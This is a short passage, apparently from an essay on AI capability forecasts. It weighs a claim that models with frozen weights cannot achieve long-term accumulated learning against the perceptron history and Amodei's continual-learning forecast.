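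The record should change our confidence in Byrnes's claim less than that. It includes one real proof of a limit, for the single-layer perceptron, and researchers got past that limit by building a different network. Byrnes has no such proof, and models with frozen weights have since passed several tests that critics thought were beyond them. But none of those tests lasted long enough to require the years of accumulated learning that Byrnes has in mind.

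The optimists' errors have mostly been about timing. If Amodei's forecast for continual learning turns out like his forecast about code, some companies will have models that learn on the job by February 2028, but Patel will still employ a video editor.
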